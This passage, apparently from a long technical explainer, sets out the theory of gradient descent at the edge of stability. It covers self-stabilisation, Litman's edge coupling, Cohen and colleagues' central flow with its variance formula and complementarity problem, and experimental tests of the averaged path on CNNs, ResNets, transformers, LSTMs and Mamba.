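The cubic term stops the bounce from growing once e² reaches ½√η·v, and the bounce shrinks as v slowly decreases. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for a large region of starting points and small η, gradient descent converges to a minimum whose sharpness is below 2/η by less than 20η/3.

The simpler loss (1 − xy)² has no cubic term, so only the drift limits the oscillation. The weights follow half an ellipse around the point where the sharpness is 2/η. They end about as far below 2/η as they began above it, so a sharper start leads to a flatter minimum. In this pair of models, flattening isn't necessary to keep the oscillation bounded, but it determines whether training ends close to 2/η or overshoots it.

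Song and Yun (2023), in *Trajectory Alignment*, found the same pattern with a different pair of coordinates. They consider a network trained on one example, with output error p and loss ℓ(p). Their second coordinate, q, is 2/η divided by the curvature that the loss would have if the error were zero. For small η, one step is approximately

p → p(1 − 2r(p)/q), with r(p) = ℓ′(p)/p

For these losses, r(p) equals 1 when the error p is zero and falls as p moves away from zero in either direction. If q is below 1, the error settles into a two-step orbit, alternating between the two values of p where r(p) = q. With ℓ(p) = ln cosh p and q = 0.9, for example, these values are about 0.58 and −0.58.

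The curve r(p) = q is part of a bifurcation diagram, which plots where an iteration ends up for each value of a control parameter. In Song and Yun's runs, gradient descent from different starting weights first reached this curve and then moved along it to the point p = 0, q = 1, where the sharpness is 2/η. They proved this for a two-layer linear network and for a single nonlinear neuron, assuming a single training example in both cases. In experiments, they also saw the pattern in networks trained on real-world data and in networks up to ten layers deep, where it was clearer in wide networks.

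Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, brings these models under Chen and Bruna's condition. Gan gives the name product-stability to the quantity P = 3(l‴)² − l″l⁗ and studies losses of the form l(xy). Suppose that P is positive at the minimum of l, that η is small, and that training starts near the valley floor with a sharpness slightly above 2/η. The product xy then quickly approaches a two-step orbit, while x² + y², which is proportional to the sharpness on the floor, slowly falls. As long as the start isn't too close to the limit, the final sharpness is

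2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/P + smaller terms

For Zhu and colleagues' loss, l″ = 2 and P = 96, so the sharpness ends η/2 below the limit, within the range they proved. For plain squared error, P is zero and the theorem doesn't apply, which fits the overshoot in (1 − xy)². Binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for two classes, has a positive P everywhere. The convergence theorem applies to it when the labels are soft, such as 0.9 instead of 1, because the loss then has a minimum at a finite output.

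### The edge coupling

Every orbit so far has an average curvature of 2/η between its two ends. In the one-weight example, the curvature is 1 at the centre and 0.857 at the ends, and its average over the step is 0.952. Litman explains this with a function of two settings of the weights, the edge coupling:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

Setting the gradient of A with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), which is one step of gradient descent from w to w′. Doing the same for w′ gives w = w′ − η∇L(w′), a step from w′ back to w. Both equations hold at a critical point of A, so gradient descent either stays at one point, if w = w′, or alternates between w and w′ in a two-step orbit.

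In terms of the centre c and the displacement δ, half the edge coupling is

½(L(c + δ) + L(c − δ)) − ‖δ‖²/η

*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) uses this function to test whether a two-step orbit is stable, and also to build averaged flows. If the Hessian is the same at both ends of the orbit, the orbit is stable exactly when the function curves upwards in every direction of c and downwards in every direction of δ. For the one-weight example with c = 0, the function is about 0.024δ² − ¼δ⁴, which has its maxima at δ = ±0.218. With steepening walls, the last term is +¼δ⁴, so there is no maximum and no orbit.

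Litman also uses the edge coupling to explain why 2/η appears in long training runs. If d is a step and r is a weighted average of the curvature along it, the loss changes by

−½‖d‖²(2/η − r)

Adding up all the steps gives

average of r = 2/η − 2(L_start − L_end)/Σ‖d‖²

where the average gives each step a weight of ‖d‖². If the weights keep bouncing while the loss stays bounded, the sum of squared steps grows without limit and the last term vanishes. The average curvature along the steps must then approach 2/η, whatever is limiting the bounce. In Litman's runs at four learning rates, it did so within 4,000 steps.

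Litman presents this as the reason training is forced to a curvature of 2/η from any starting point, but the formula doesn't ensure that the oscillations persist. On a parabola with curvature 5 and η = 0.1, the steps shrink so fast that the sum of their squares stays finite, and the formula gives an average curvature of 5, well below 2/η = 20. Progressive sharpening, or a starting curvature above 2/η, still has to cause the instability.

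### Which effect limits the bounce in networks

The two accounts predict different curvatures at the centre of the bounce. If only the shape of the walls matters, the curvature there stays above 2/η and the bounce never ends at a fixed learning rate. In the one-weight example, the loss remains 0.023 above its minimum forever. If drift matters, the curvature at the centre falls towards 2/η, or stays near it while progressive sharpening pushes it up. Once the sharpening stops, the bounce can die out and the loss can reach its minimum.

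Most experiments measure the sharpness at the weights themselves, which can't settle the question. In the one-weight example, this measurement would be 0.857, below the limit, even though the curvature at the centre is above it. Wall shape can also produce part of the rise in sharpness that follows a cut in the learning rate, because smaller oscillations keep the weights closer to the highly curved centre.

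Runs that converge are more informative because the weights and the centre then coincide. Zhu and colleagues trained a five-layer network on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a fixed learning rate of 0.01. The loss went to zero and the sharpness ended at 199.97, just under the limit of 200. The small networks that Wu, Ma and E trained in 2018 also reached very low losses at fixed learning rates, many with a sharpness just below the limit. Oscillation around a minimum whose sharpness stays above the limit can't end this way. Near the end of Zhu and colleagues' run, the path followed a parabola, as it does in their two-weight model, where flattening walls and drift act together.

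Direct measurements of the derivative condition provide less evidence about which effect stabilizes the oscillations. Chen and Bruna found that their one-direction condition held in networks trained on handwritten digits. Gan computed Mulayoff and Stich's version for a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and found it strongly positive while the sharpness hovered around the limit. Because this number combines the drift terms with the wall term, a positive value shows that a bounce can be stable but not which terms stabilize it. Gan's calculation also leaves out exactly flat directions, where nothing resists drift.

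The roles of the two effects depend on whether progressive sharpening continues. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the valley floor is level and there is no progressive sharpening, so the walls set the size of the oscillations and the drift gradually reduces the curvature. In Damian and colleagues' theory, where sharpening is steady, the balance between sharpening and drift sets the size of the oscillations, and the walls determine only how far the sharpness is from 2/η.

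## Averaging over time: how strong the penalty is

The averaging argument gave the form of the implicit sharpness penalty, ½σ²∇S, but not the value of σ², the variance of the bounces. Under steady progressive sharpening, how fast moving downhill raises the sharpness and how strongly a bounce of a given size lowers it together determine σ². Cohen and colleagues derived its value in their 2024 paper on central flows, which they expanded in 2025. A central flow is a differential equation for the time-averaged path of an oscillating optimiser. It includes the variance of the bounces but not the individual bounces.

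### Solving for the variance

Suppose that only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian has reached 2/η. The averaged weights then follow

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where one unit of time is one step of gradient descent. With α = −∇L·∇S and β = ‖∇S‖² as before, the chain rule gives the rate at which the sharpness changes:

dS/dt = ∇S·dw/dt = η(α − ½σ²β)

In real runs the sharpness hovers around 2/η. Cohen and colleagues take this observation as given and require the averaged path to stay at exactly 2/η once it gets there. The right-hand side must then be zero, and only one variance makes it so:

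σ² = 2α/β = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩/‖∇S‖²

This is the square of the balanced bounce in the self-stabilisation cycle, and in the two-weight valley it equals 1.

The learning rate η doesn't appear in the formula, whereas the label-noise and gradient-norm penalties both grow in proportion to η. Here η determines where on the landscape the weights reach the limit, and the slopes there determine the strength of the penalty.

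### Why the average is enough

With one eigenvalue at the edge of stability, gradient descent follows the predator–prey loops, so its bounce almost vanishes and then spikes instead of staying at this variance. But over one complete loop, the squared bounce averages exactly 2α/β.

If X is the size of the bounce and Y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, then Y′ = α − βX²/2. Y returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so the right-hand side averages to zero and the mean of X² is 2α/β. The other equation, X′ = XY, gives (ln X)′ = Y. Since ln X also returns to its starting value, Y averages to zero and the mean sharpness is exactly 2/η.

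The size of the loop makes no difference. The table shows three loops for α = β = 1. Time is in the units of those equations, so one unit is 100 steps when η = 0.01.

| Smallest bounce | Largest bounce | Time for one turn | Mean of X² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 2 |

On the largest loop, X² peaks at about 35, but it is above its mean for only about an eighth of the turn.

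The loops don't even have to close. In discrete time, y changes by η(α − βx²/2) at each step. Adding this up over N steps gives

mean of x² = 2α/β − 2(y_N − y₀)/(ηβN)

If the sharpness stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks towards zero as N grows, whatever pattern the bounces follow. The result therefore holds even when the loops don't close exactly, which they do only in continuous time. The calculation does require α and β to stay nearly constant over the N steps.

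Berthier obtains the same identity for valleys with one steep direction, with σ² as the average over one period of the self-stabilisation cycle. This specifies the averaging window, which Cohen and colleagues had reason to leave open because the length of a cycle varies with the size of the loop, as the table shows.

So gradient descent lowers the sharpness in short bursts, and the central flow applies the same average push continuously.

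### Removing one direction from the gradient

Putting the formula for σ² back into the flow gives

dw/dt = −η[∇L − (∇L·∇S/‖∇S‖²)∇S]

The bracket is the gradient without its component along ∇S. At the edge of stability, the averaged path therefore follows a gradient flow that moves downhill only in directions that leave the sharpness unchanged.

To see this in the valley, add a third weight, v, along which the loss falls and the curvature stays constant:

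L = ½yx² − ½y − v

On the floor, the downhill direction has a component of ½ along y and 1 along v. Below the limit, which is y = 20 when η = 0.1, the flow moves along both. When y reaches the limit, the flow stops moving along y and continues along v at the same speed.

Cohen and colleagues point out that infinitely many flows keep the sharpness at 2/η, so writing down this projected flow from that fact alone would be a guess. Doubling the speed along v, for example, would also keep the sharpness there. The averaging argument gives a single flow because the oscillation pushes the weights only along −∇S. This flow makes the smallest change to the downhill direction that stops the sharpness from rising. For the adaptive optimisers they also study, the same guess would give the wrong flow.

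The projected gradient descent of Damian and colleagues follows nearly the same path as the central flow, but it requires an extra condition on the gradient along u that some models can't meet. The central flow doesn't require that condition, but it isn't covered by their proof.

### A cap on curvature

The word "penalty" suggests a term with a fixed weight, like the penalties that people add to a loss by hand. The implicit sharpness penalty doesn't work like that. Take a valley whose floor has a lowest point at y = m:

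L = ½yx² + ¼(y − m)²

As before, the curvature across the valley is y, and the limit is 20 with η = 0.1. The table compares the central flow with the gradient flow of the loss plus a fixed penalty of 1.5S. Both start on the valley floor at low curvature.

| Lowest point of the floor, m | Final curvature, fixed penalty | Final curvature, central flow | Final weight ½σ² in the central flow |
|---|---|---|---|
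| 15 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| 21 | 18 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 21 | 20 | 2 |

The fixed penalty always lowers the final curvature by 3, which is unnecessary when m is 15 and not enough when m is 24. The central flow gives the penalty no weight if the curvature never reaches the limit, and otherwise gives it just enough weight to hold the curvature at the limit.

A weight that behaves this way is a Lagrange multiplier. To minimise L subject to S ≤ 2/η, one adds μ(S − 2/η) to the loss, where the multiplier μ can't be negative and must be zero whenever S is below 2/η. Berthier interprets σ² as this multiplier, up to the factor of ½ in the flow, so μ = ½σ². In *Rod Flow* (2026), Regis and Chewi interpret Σ, the matrix version of σ², the same way.

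Where the weights come to rest, the multiplier ½σ² also gives the rate at which the final loss would fall if the curvature limit were raised. In the last row of the table, ½σ² is 2, and raising the limit from 20 to 20.1 would lower the final loss from 4 to about 3.8, or about 2 per unit of curvature. A large oscillation variance therefore means that the loss would fall steeply if the limit were raised.

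If moving downhill lowers the sharpness, α is negative and the formula 2α/β would give a negative variance. The complete rule for one eigenvalue is

σ² = max(2α/β, 0)

With σ² at zero, the path follows the ordinary gradient flow back into the stable region.

In many runs the penalty is absent for much of training, and in some it never appears. Cohen and colleagues worked out in 2021 which learning rates lead to the edge of stability. Let λ₀ be the sharpness at the start and λ_max the highest sharpness along the gradient flow. If η is below 2/λ_max, gradient descent tracks the gradient flow throughout training. If η is between 2/λ_max and 2/λ₀, gradient descent tracks the flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η. For the VGG network whose sharpness reached 2,227.6 under gradient flow, these intermediate learning rates run from about 0.0009 to 0.32.

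Gradient descent therefore limits the curvature but does not necessarily reach the flattest solution. On a level floor, where every point has the same loss, α is zero, so the central flow stops wherever it arrives, even at a sharpness of exactly 2/η. The downhill slope that raises the sharpness also sustains the oscillation, so the oscillation dies out when the slope disappears. Label noise and normalised gradient descent continue to lower the curvature on a level floor.

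### Several steep directions

In many runs, more than one eigenvalue reaches the limit. If k of them have done so, the bounces and the curvatures interact through a number of quantities that grows as k², and the motion is often chaotic. The averaged path is still manageable. It follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩]

and the task is to find the covariance matrix Σ. Cohen and colleagues impose three conditions:

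- No eigenvalue of the Hessian rises above 2/η.
- The weights oscillate only in directions whose curvature is exactly 2/η, so Σ is zero in all others.
- Σ is a covariance matrix, so it can't give any direction a negative variance.

Applying these conditions at a single moment doesn't determine Σ. Σ = 0 satisfies all three even at the edge, but an eigenvalue of H would pass the limit an instant later. Determining Σ therefore also requires looking at rates of change. Let A = (2/η)I − H, where I is the identity matrix, so that A measures how far the curvature in each direction is below the limit. In the directions at the edge, A is zero, and its rate of change is a fixed matrix, which comes from moving downhill, plus a matrix that depends linearly on Σ. This rate can't be negative in any of those directions, or the curvature would pass the limit. Σ can be nonzero only where the rate is zero,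 because a direction whose curvature is falling is about to leave the edge and stop oscillating.

This is a semidefinite complementarity problem. "Complementarity" means that at least one of two nonnegative quantities must be zero. Such problems are common in contact mechanics. For example, a wall exerts no force on an approaching particle until contact, and then pushes exactly hard enough to cancel its motion. Similarly, the averaged weights reach the boundary of the stable region and slide along it.

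The problem has exactly one solution if every nonzero symmetric matrix Σ, restricted to the directions at the edge, would exert a nonzero push on the weights. This condition held in all of Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

Berthier's valley with two steep directions makes a good example. Its Hessian across the valley has y₁ and y₂ on the diagonal and y₃/√2 off it. Up to a common factor, Berthier's floor drops by 2, 1 and 1 for each unit of y₁, y₂ and y₃. Suppose that both eigenvalues are at the limit, with y₁ = y₂ = 2/η and y₃ = 0. To hold them there, the oscillation has to cancel all three slopes:

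½Σ₁₁ = 2, ½Σ₂₂ = 1, Σ₁₂/√2 = 1

so Σ₁₁ = 4, Σ₂₂ = 2 and Σ₁₂ ≈ 1.41.

A steady bounce between two points can't have this covariance, because Σ₁₁Σ₂₂ would then equal Σ₁₂², and here they are 8 and 2. The bounce has to keep changing its size and direction to have the right covariance on average. According to Berthier, this is why fluctuations die down in networks with one eigenvalue at the edge but persist in networks with several. Berthier trained a network with two hidden layers on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.03. The swings in its sharpness shrank while one eigenvalue was at the edge, then grew and stayed larger when a second reached it.

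Suppose instead that the floor still drops by 2 per unit of y₁ but rises by 1 per unit of y₂ and is level along y₃. Holding both eigenvalues at the limit would require Σ₂₂ = −2, which is impossible because Σ₂₂ can't be negative. The complementarity problem gives Σ₁₁ = 4 and sets the other entries of Σ to zero. The first eigenvalue then stays at the limit, while y₂ falls by η per step and the second eigenvalue drops below the limit. Solving the three equations without the conditions would wrongly have kept both eigenvalues at the limit.

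The solution holds every eigenvalue at the edge exactly in place almost all the time. When an eigenvalue arrives at the edge or leaves it, Σ jumps and the path has a kink. In a small vision transformer that Cohen and colleagues trained with η = 0.01, the largest eigenvalue reached the edge, at 200, around step 2,900, and the next reached it around step 3,600. Σ was therefore zero at first, then covered one direction, then two.

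The flow still follows a projection of −∇L. This is the direction closest to −∇L among those that, to first order, raise none of the eigenvalues at the limit. If −∇L is already one of these directions, the flow follows −∇L itself.

### The loss on the floor and on the walls

The central flow runs close to the valley floor, but gradient descent spends its time on the walls, where the loss is higher. The flow predicts how much higher. Expanding the loss to second order around the averaged weights w(t), and averaging over the oscillation, gives L(w(t)) + ½⟨H, Σ⟩. Every direction in which Σ is nonzero has a curvature of 2/η, so

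average loss ≈ L(w(t)) + tr Σ/η

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. In the two-weight valley with η = 0.1, the floor at y = 20 has a loss of −10 and the oscillation adds 1/0.1 = 10. The prediction is zero, which is exactly the loss at x = ±1.

The squared length of the gradient has a similar formula, ‖∇L‖² + (4/η²) tr Σ. In the valley this gives 400.25, of which 400 comes from bouncing between the walls and 0.25 from the slope along the floor. Almost all of the gradient measured during such a run therefore comes from the bouncing and cancels over time.

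In practice, the predicted average matches a smoothed training curve. The loss on the floor is closer to the loss after averaging the weights over recent steps, or after lowering the learning rate at the end of training so that the bouncing dies out.

Along the central flow, the loss never rises. With one eigenvalue at the edge, the chain rule gives

dL/dt = −η(‖∇L‖² − α²/β)

The bracket is the squared length of the gradient after the projection, so it can't be negative. Cohen and colleagues prove the same for any number of eigenvalues. The guarantee covers only the loss on the floor, so the average loss can still rise for a while if the oscillations grow, because tr Σ/η grows with them.

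The formula also shows how much the cap slows the decrease in loss. From the same weights, gradient flow would lower the loss at the rate η‖∇L‖², so the central flow is slower by ηα²/β. In the three-weight valley, the loss on the floor falls by 0.125 per step before the weights reach the limit and by 0.1 per step afterward. In the two-weight valley there is no v to move along, so progress stops at y = 20, even though the floor continues downhill.

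### Two effects of the learning rate

In the projected form of the flow, the learning rate η sets both the speed and, through the limit 2/η, the size of the stable region. Of these two effects, only the second changes the path through weight space. A larger η therefore confines training to a smaller set of weights and makes it move through that set faster.

Both effects are visible in the two-weight valley, where the larger learning rate lowers the floor loss faster at first but stops at a higher loss. Starting on the floor at y = 10 with η = 0.1, y increases by 0.05 per step, reaches its limit of 20 after 200 steps, and stays there with a floor loss of −10. With η = 0.05, y takes 400 steps to reach 20 from the same start, but it continues to 40, which it reaches after 1,200 steps in total, with a floor loss of −20.

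In the 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues plotted sharpness against η times the number of steps, and the curves for different learning rates coincided until each run reached its own limit. They also report that when networks are trained with full batches, larger learning rates mostly lower the loss faster, as long as training doesn't diverge.

### Steps without a proof

On the paper's companion web page, *How does gradient descent work?*, Cohen and Damian explain the reasoning behind their derivation. They assume that some differential equation describes the averaged path, argue that only one equation makes sense, and check it against training runs. They call a rigorous proof an important open problem, and say it would need assumptions about the loss that they wouldn't know how to justify.

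The most consequential assumption is the cap, which the derivation imposes without explaining. Self-stabilisation explains it for a single eigenvalue, but for several at once the support is mainly experimental. The cap is also approximate. The shape of the valley walls can shift it, and Marion found that with several eigenvalues at the edge, the sharpness under gradient descent settles somewhat above it.

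The flow also relies on the approximations used for the averaged gradient. One of them leaves out displacements outside the steepest directions, so it ignores the swings along ∇S that make the sharpness fluctuate. Cohen and colleagues use only three properties of the average: the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, a constant is its own average, and the sharpness at the averaged weights is 2/η.

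Below the limit, the central flow relies on gradient descent staying close to gradient flow. It does in practice, but nobody has explained why it stays so close. The known bounds on the distance between the two grow exponentially with time and are far too pessimistic. The central flow is also undefined for weights that start outside the stable region.

Another difference is that the central flow applies the full penalty as soon as the sharpness reaches 2/η, while gradient descent's oscillations first have to grow from almost nothing. In Cohen and colleagues' vision transformer, gradient descent was therefore closer to the plain gradient flow than to the central flow for a short time after the sharpness reached this limit. A flow that holds the sharpness at the limit also can't reproduce its overshoot and swings, which this delay causes.

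## Tests of the averaged path on neural networks

The central flow is unproven, so its credibility depends on how well it matches real training runs. Cohen and colleagues tested this by running gradient descent and the flow side by side. After every step of gradient descent, they advanced the flow by one unit of time, without ever resetting it to gradient descent's path. Small errors in the flow's direction could therefore add up over thousands of steps. They also ran the plain gradient flow from the same starting weights, as a baseline without the sharpness penalty.

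### Thirty-six training runs

The tests covered six kinds of network. A convolutional network (CNN), a ResNet and a vision transformer learned to classify images from 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats. The other three process sequences: an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time, a Transformer, and Mamba, a newer alternative to the Transformer. They learned to sort lists of eight numbers between 1 and 4, using 1,000 example lists (250 for Mamba). The tests ran gradient descent on each network at three learning rates with each of two losses, squared error and cross-entropy, for a total of 36 runs.

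| Network | Layers | Learning rates η | Limits 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 4 | 0.005, 0.0067, 0.01 | 400, 300, 200 |
| ResNet | 20 | 0.01, 0.0133, 0.02 | 200, 150, 100 |
| Vision transformer | 3 | 0.01, 0.0133, 0.02 | 200, 150, 100 |
| LSTM | 2 | 0.0133, 0.02, 0.04 | 150, 100, 50 |
| Transformer | 4 | 0.01, 0.0133, 0.02 | 200, 150, 100 |
| Mamba | 2 | 0.01, 0.0133, 0.02 | 200, 150, 100 |

Each comparison started after 10 to 15 ordinary steps of gradient descent. Some runs began above the stability limit, where the central flow is undefined, and dropped below it during those steps. The initial steps sometimes improved the match even when the sharpness began below the limit, possibly because the first gradients are so large. The team stopped the gradient flow once its sharpness reached fifty times the limit, because following it accurately any further would have taken too long.

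To compare the flow's predicted averages with gradient descent, the team smoothed the measured values over neighbouring steps with a Gaussian window. They chose the width by eye for some plots, including those in the main paper, but used a single width for all 36 runs in the appendix. Changing the width makes the measured curve smoother or rougher but does not change its general level much. The distance between the two sets of weights involves no smoothing.

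Gradient descent generally stayed close to the central flow and was much further from the gradient flow. The central flow also matched the smoothed loss, the smoothed squared length of the gradient, the size of the oscillations and the network's outputs on individual examples. Cohen and colleagues present these results as plotted curves and don't set a numerical standard for a good match.

### A vision transformer at η = 0.01

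The team's main example is a vision transformer trained with squared error and η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. Until about step 2,900, the sharpness is below 200 and the central flow is the same as the gradient flow.

From then until about step 3,600, one eigenvalue is at the edge, and the formula 2α/β predicts the variance σ² at each moment. The measured variance is the squared displacement of gradient descent from the central flow along the steepest direction, smoothed over time. The squared displacement rises and falls in sharp bursts as the self-stabilisation cycle repeats, but its smoothed value follows the prediction closely. The comparison is demanding because the displacement is measured from the flow rather than from gradient descent's own average, so if the flow were off-centre by a distance b, the measured variance would be too large by b².

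A second eigenvalue reaches 200 around step 3,600, and the weights start to bounce in two directions. Later, three eigenvalues are at the edge. The squared displacements in the three directions look erratic, but their smoothed values follow the matching eigenvalues of the predicted covariance Σ. The plots don't show the correlations between these directions, which should be zero if Σ is right.

Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow throughout the run, but moved far from the gradient flow once training reached the edge of stability.

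The loss was consistently higher along gradient descent's path than along the central flow. When the predicted contribution of the oscillations, tr Σ/η, was added to the flow's loss, it matched gradient descent's smoothed loss. Adding (4/η²) tr Σ similarly corrected the squared gradient. At η = 0.01, a total variance of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the loss and 40 to the squared gradient, so errors in Σ would clearly affect both predictions. The network's outputs needed no correction. They followed the same overall course under both, oscillating under gradient descent and changing smoothly under the flow. Accuracy on new images, measured near the centre of the oscillations for gradient descent, was nearly the same for both.

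The paper's companion web page, *Part I: how does gradient descent work?*, shows a vision transformer at η = 0.02, where the limit is 100. The first three eigenvalues reached that limit around step 1,750, just after step 2,000 and shortly before step 3,000. The flow again matched the variance in each direction.

### Evidence for the mechanism

Cohen and colleagues built the flow to keep its sharpness at 2/η, and the web page calls this part of the match "not particularly interesting". The variance is a better test. The formula for σ² uses only the slopes of the loss and of the sharpness at the flow's own position, with no constant that could be fitted to the run. The formula also assumes that the oscillations alone cancel progressive sharpening. If some other effect cancelled half of the sharpening, the oscillations would need only half the predicted variance to hold the sharpness steady.

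The distance in weight space between gradient descent and the central flow tests the parts of the motion that the sharpness doesn't capture. Most other flows that keep the sharpness at 2/η would drift away from gradient descent. The central flow stays close, which suggests that the oscillations affect the long-term path mainly through the term ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩.

These experiments also help to decide whether drift or the shape of the valley walls limits the bounce, because Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness not at the weights themselves but at

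¼(w_{t−1} + 2w_t + w_{t+1})

where w_t is the set of weights at step t. If the weights alternate between c + δ and c − δ, this average is exactly c, the centre of the bounce. The sharpness there hovered around 2/η, as it should if drift limits the bounce. With flattening walls alone, it would have stayed above the limit.

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, tested the effect of the sharpness penalty by removing it from the central flow. They trained a four-layer fully connected network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes and tracked how closely the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of output derivatives, aligned with the training labels. The derivation of the central flow does not use this alignment, but the flow reproduced how the alignment changed under gradient descent at several learning rates, including the higher alignment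 at larger learning rates. They then started from three points along the flow at η = 0.1 and continued for 100 units of time without the penalty. Each time, the alignment was lower than along the central flow. The paths differed only in the penalty, so the penalty must have increased the alignment.

### Large learning rates

The flow became less accurate as the learning rate increased. Cohen and colleagues trained a CNN with squared error at three learning rates, and the distance between gradient descent and the flow grew faster at the larger ones. At those rates, the network's output on a test image differed visibly between the two paths, although the flow still predicted the loss curve well.

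With very large learning rates, gradient descent sometimes diverged partway through training despite starting below the stability limit. The central flow never diverges in this way. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a corrected flow could follow such runs or whether the motion is too chaotic for any flow to follow.

The two-weight valley from the first section shows one way this can happen. The balanced bounce has size 1 at every learning rate, but a larger η lowers the limit and makes each bounce change the curvature more. Suppose training starts at the limit with a bounce of 0.1. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20, and the bounce grows to 2.9 and then shrinks as the curvature dips slightly below 20. With η = 1, the limit is 2, and the bounce reaches 6.8 on the sixth step. The seventh step then takes the curvature from 2.3 to −20.6, which turns the valley into a ridge, and the weights keep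 moving away from it. The central flow stays at a curvature of 2 because it has no large bounces that could overshoot.

### Walls that aren't parabolas

The flow can also mispredict Σ when the loss across the valley is too far from quadratic. Cohen and colleagues show this with a CNN trained with logistic loss to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. During a stretch of training when one eigenvalue was at the edge and the cycles had died down to a steady two-step bounce, the sharpness at the centre of the bounce was noticeably below 2/η, and the measured variance differed noticeably from the prediction.

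The derivation approximates the loss by a cubic polynomial around the centre of the bounce. The curvature of a cubic changes at a constant rate along the line between the two ends of the bounce, so its average along that line equals its value at the centre. This average is 2/η in any steady two-step bounce, so the curvature at the centre must also be 2/η if the cubic approximation holds.

Now suppose the curvature increases away from the centre of the valley, so that the loss across it is ½Sx² + ¼Qx⁴ with Q positive. For a bounce between x = a and x = −a, the curvature is S at the centre, S + 3Qa² at the ends and S + Qa² on average over the segment between them. With η = 0.01 and Qa² = 10, a steady bounce has a curvature of 190 at the centre, 220 at the ends and 200 on average.

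The central flow, however, holds the sharpness at 200, so it is in a different place from the centre of the bounce, and its σ² comes from the slopes at its own position. The penalty ½σ²∇S also leaves out the terms of order a⁴ in the average push. Both errors can give the penalty the wrong strength, and the two paths gradually separate.

To check this explanation, Cohen and colleagues measured the curvature in the steepest direction at points between one set of weights and the next. If the loss were cubic, this curvature would change linearly between the two sets, but the change was far from linear. When they instead trained a CNN on a two-class task with squared error, the change was close to linear, and the flow predicted the variance accurately.

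Even in the failed case, the low sharpness at the centre is evidence for drift, because it means that the valley walls steepened with height. Something other than the shape of the walls must therefore have kept the oscillation bounded.

Damian and colleagues' correction for the shape of the walls covers such cases when one direction is unstable. Cohen and colleagues left extending it to several steep directions for future work. They expect the walls could steepen in some directions and flatten in others.

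They found that batch normalisation, a standard part of a ResNet, often produces walls of this kind, so they replaced it with group normalisation. The ResNet results therefore don't show how well the flow works on a ResNet with batch normalisation.

### Activation functions with corners

The derivation needs a loss with at least three derivatives, which excludes the common ReLU activation, because its graph has a corner at zero. The CNN and the ResNet used GeLU, a smooth alternative. Cohen and colleagues tested what happens in between with the function

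x Φ(bx)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Setting b = 1 gives GeLU, and as b grows the function approaches ReLU. The larger b was, the faster gradient descent separated from the central flow.

A larger b squeezes the bend in the function into a narrower range, which makes the peaks of its second, third and fourth derivatives b, b² and b³ times as high as GeLU's. At b = 20, these factors are 20, 400 and 8,000, so a cubic approximation is accurate only for much smaller bounces. The flow still predicted the overall loss curve at b = 20, where the function is already very close to ReLU, but it predicted the weights and outputs less accurately. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of an image, often causes similar trouble because it isn't smooth either.

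### Spikes and cross-entropy

In a CNN trained with cross-entropy and η = 0.01, the loss and the gradient spiked every few hundred steps. At each spike, the distance between gradient descent and the flow jumped. A smooth flow can capture the average effect of many moderate bounces but not a sudden large displacement. *Rod Flow* describes the same difficulty in large networks, where the gradient occasionally grows by orders of magnitude and moves the weights in a way that no differential equation can reproduce.

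Such spikes are fairly common in full-batch training with cross-entropy, especially near the end, and so are walls that don't fit the cubic approximation. As a result, the flow was often less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error. Its predictions of the loss were sometimes slightly off with cross-entropy, mostly at the end of training and at the larger learning rates. Cohen and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for the spikes or the walls.

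### Tests by other researchers

Regis and Chewi tested the central flow in *Rod Flow* on a three-layer fully connected network, a three-layer CNN and a two-layer Transformer. The central flow stayed orders of magnitude closer to gradient descent than the gradient flow did. However, they started the flows only after gradient descent's oscillations had become regular, so the test skips the turbulent period just after the sharpness reaches the limit, when the central flow is most likely to differ from gradient descent. They also built on Cohen and colleagues' published code, so the two sets of results could share a programming error.

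Marion ran the central flow on a CNN with squared error and found that it tracked gradient descent on every measure compared. Jiang and colleagues also ran the flow on a VGG-11 and a ResNet-20, where it approximately matched the averaged path. Their test is not fully independent, because Jeremy Cohen co-wrote both papers.

### Cost and scale

Simulating the central flow takes far more computation than the training it describes. Cohen and colleagues divided each training step into four smaller steps of the flow. In each smaller step, they recalculated the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and selected every direction whose curvature was above 97.5% of the limit. They then did a third-derivative calculation for every pair of these directions, including each direction paired with itself. For k directions, this takes k(k + 1)/2 calculations, so ten directions need 55 per smaller step, or 220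 per step of gradient descent.

Standard software was another obstacle. PyTorch's built-in layer normalisation gave incorrect third derivatives, for reasons the team couldn't identify, so they used their own version instead. They also had to use a slow implementation of Mamba because the fast one didn't support higher derivatives.

Cohen and colleagues expect the flow to work for larger networks too, noting that the edge of stability looks much the same on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. This is good evidence that the cap on curvature holds at scale, but it doesn't test the predicted variance or the path through weight space. The later tests don't settle whether those predictions hold at scale, since Jiang and colleagues used only about twice as many images as the original experiments.

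## When the averaged path is exact, and models that track the oscillation's size

Gradient flow becomes exact as the learning rate η goes to zero, but this limit can't justify the central flow. As η shrinks, the stability threshold 2/η grows without bound, so the sharpness never reaches it, the weights never start to oscillate, and the penalty stays at zero. For the central flow to become exact, the learning rate times the sharpness has to stay near 2 while something else becomes small.

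### A valley with very steep walls

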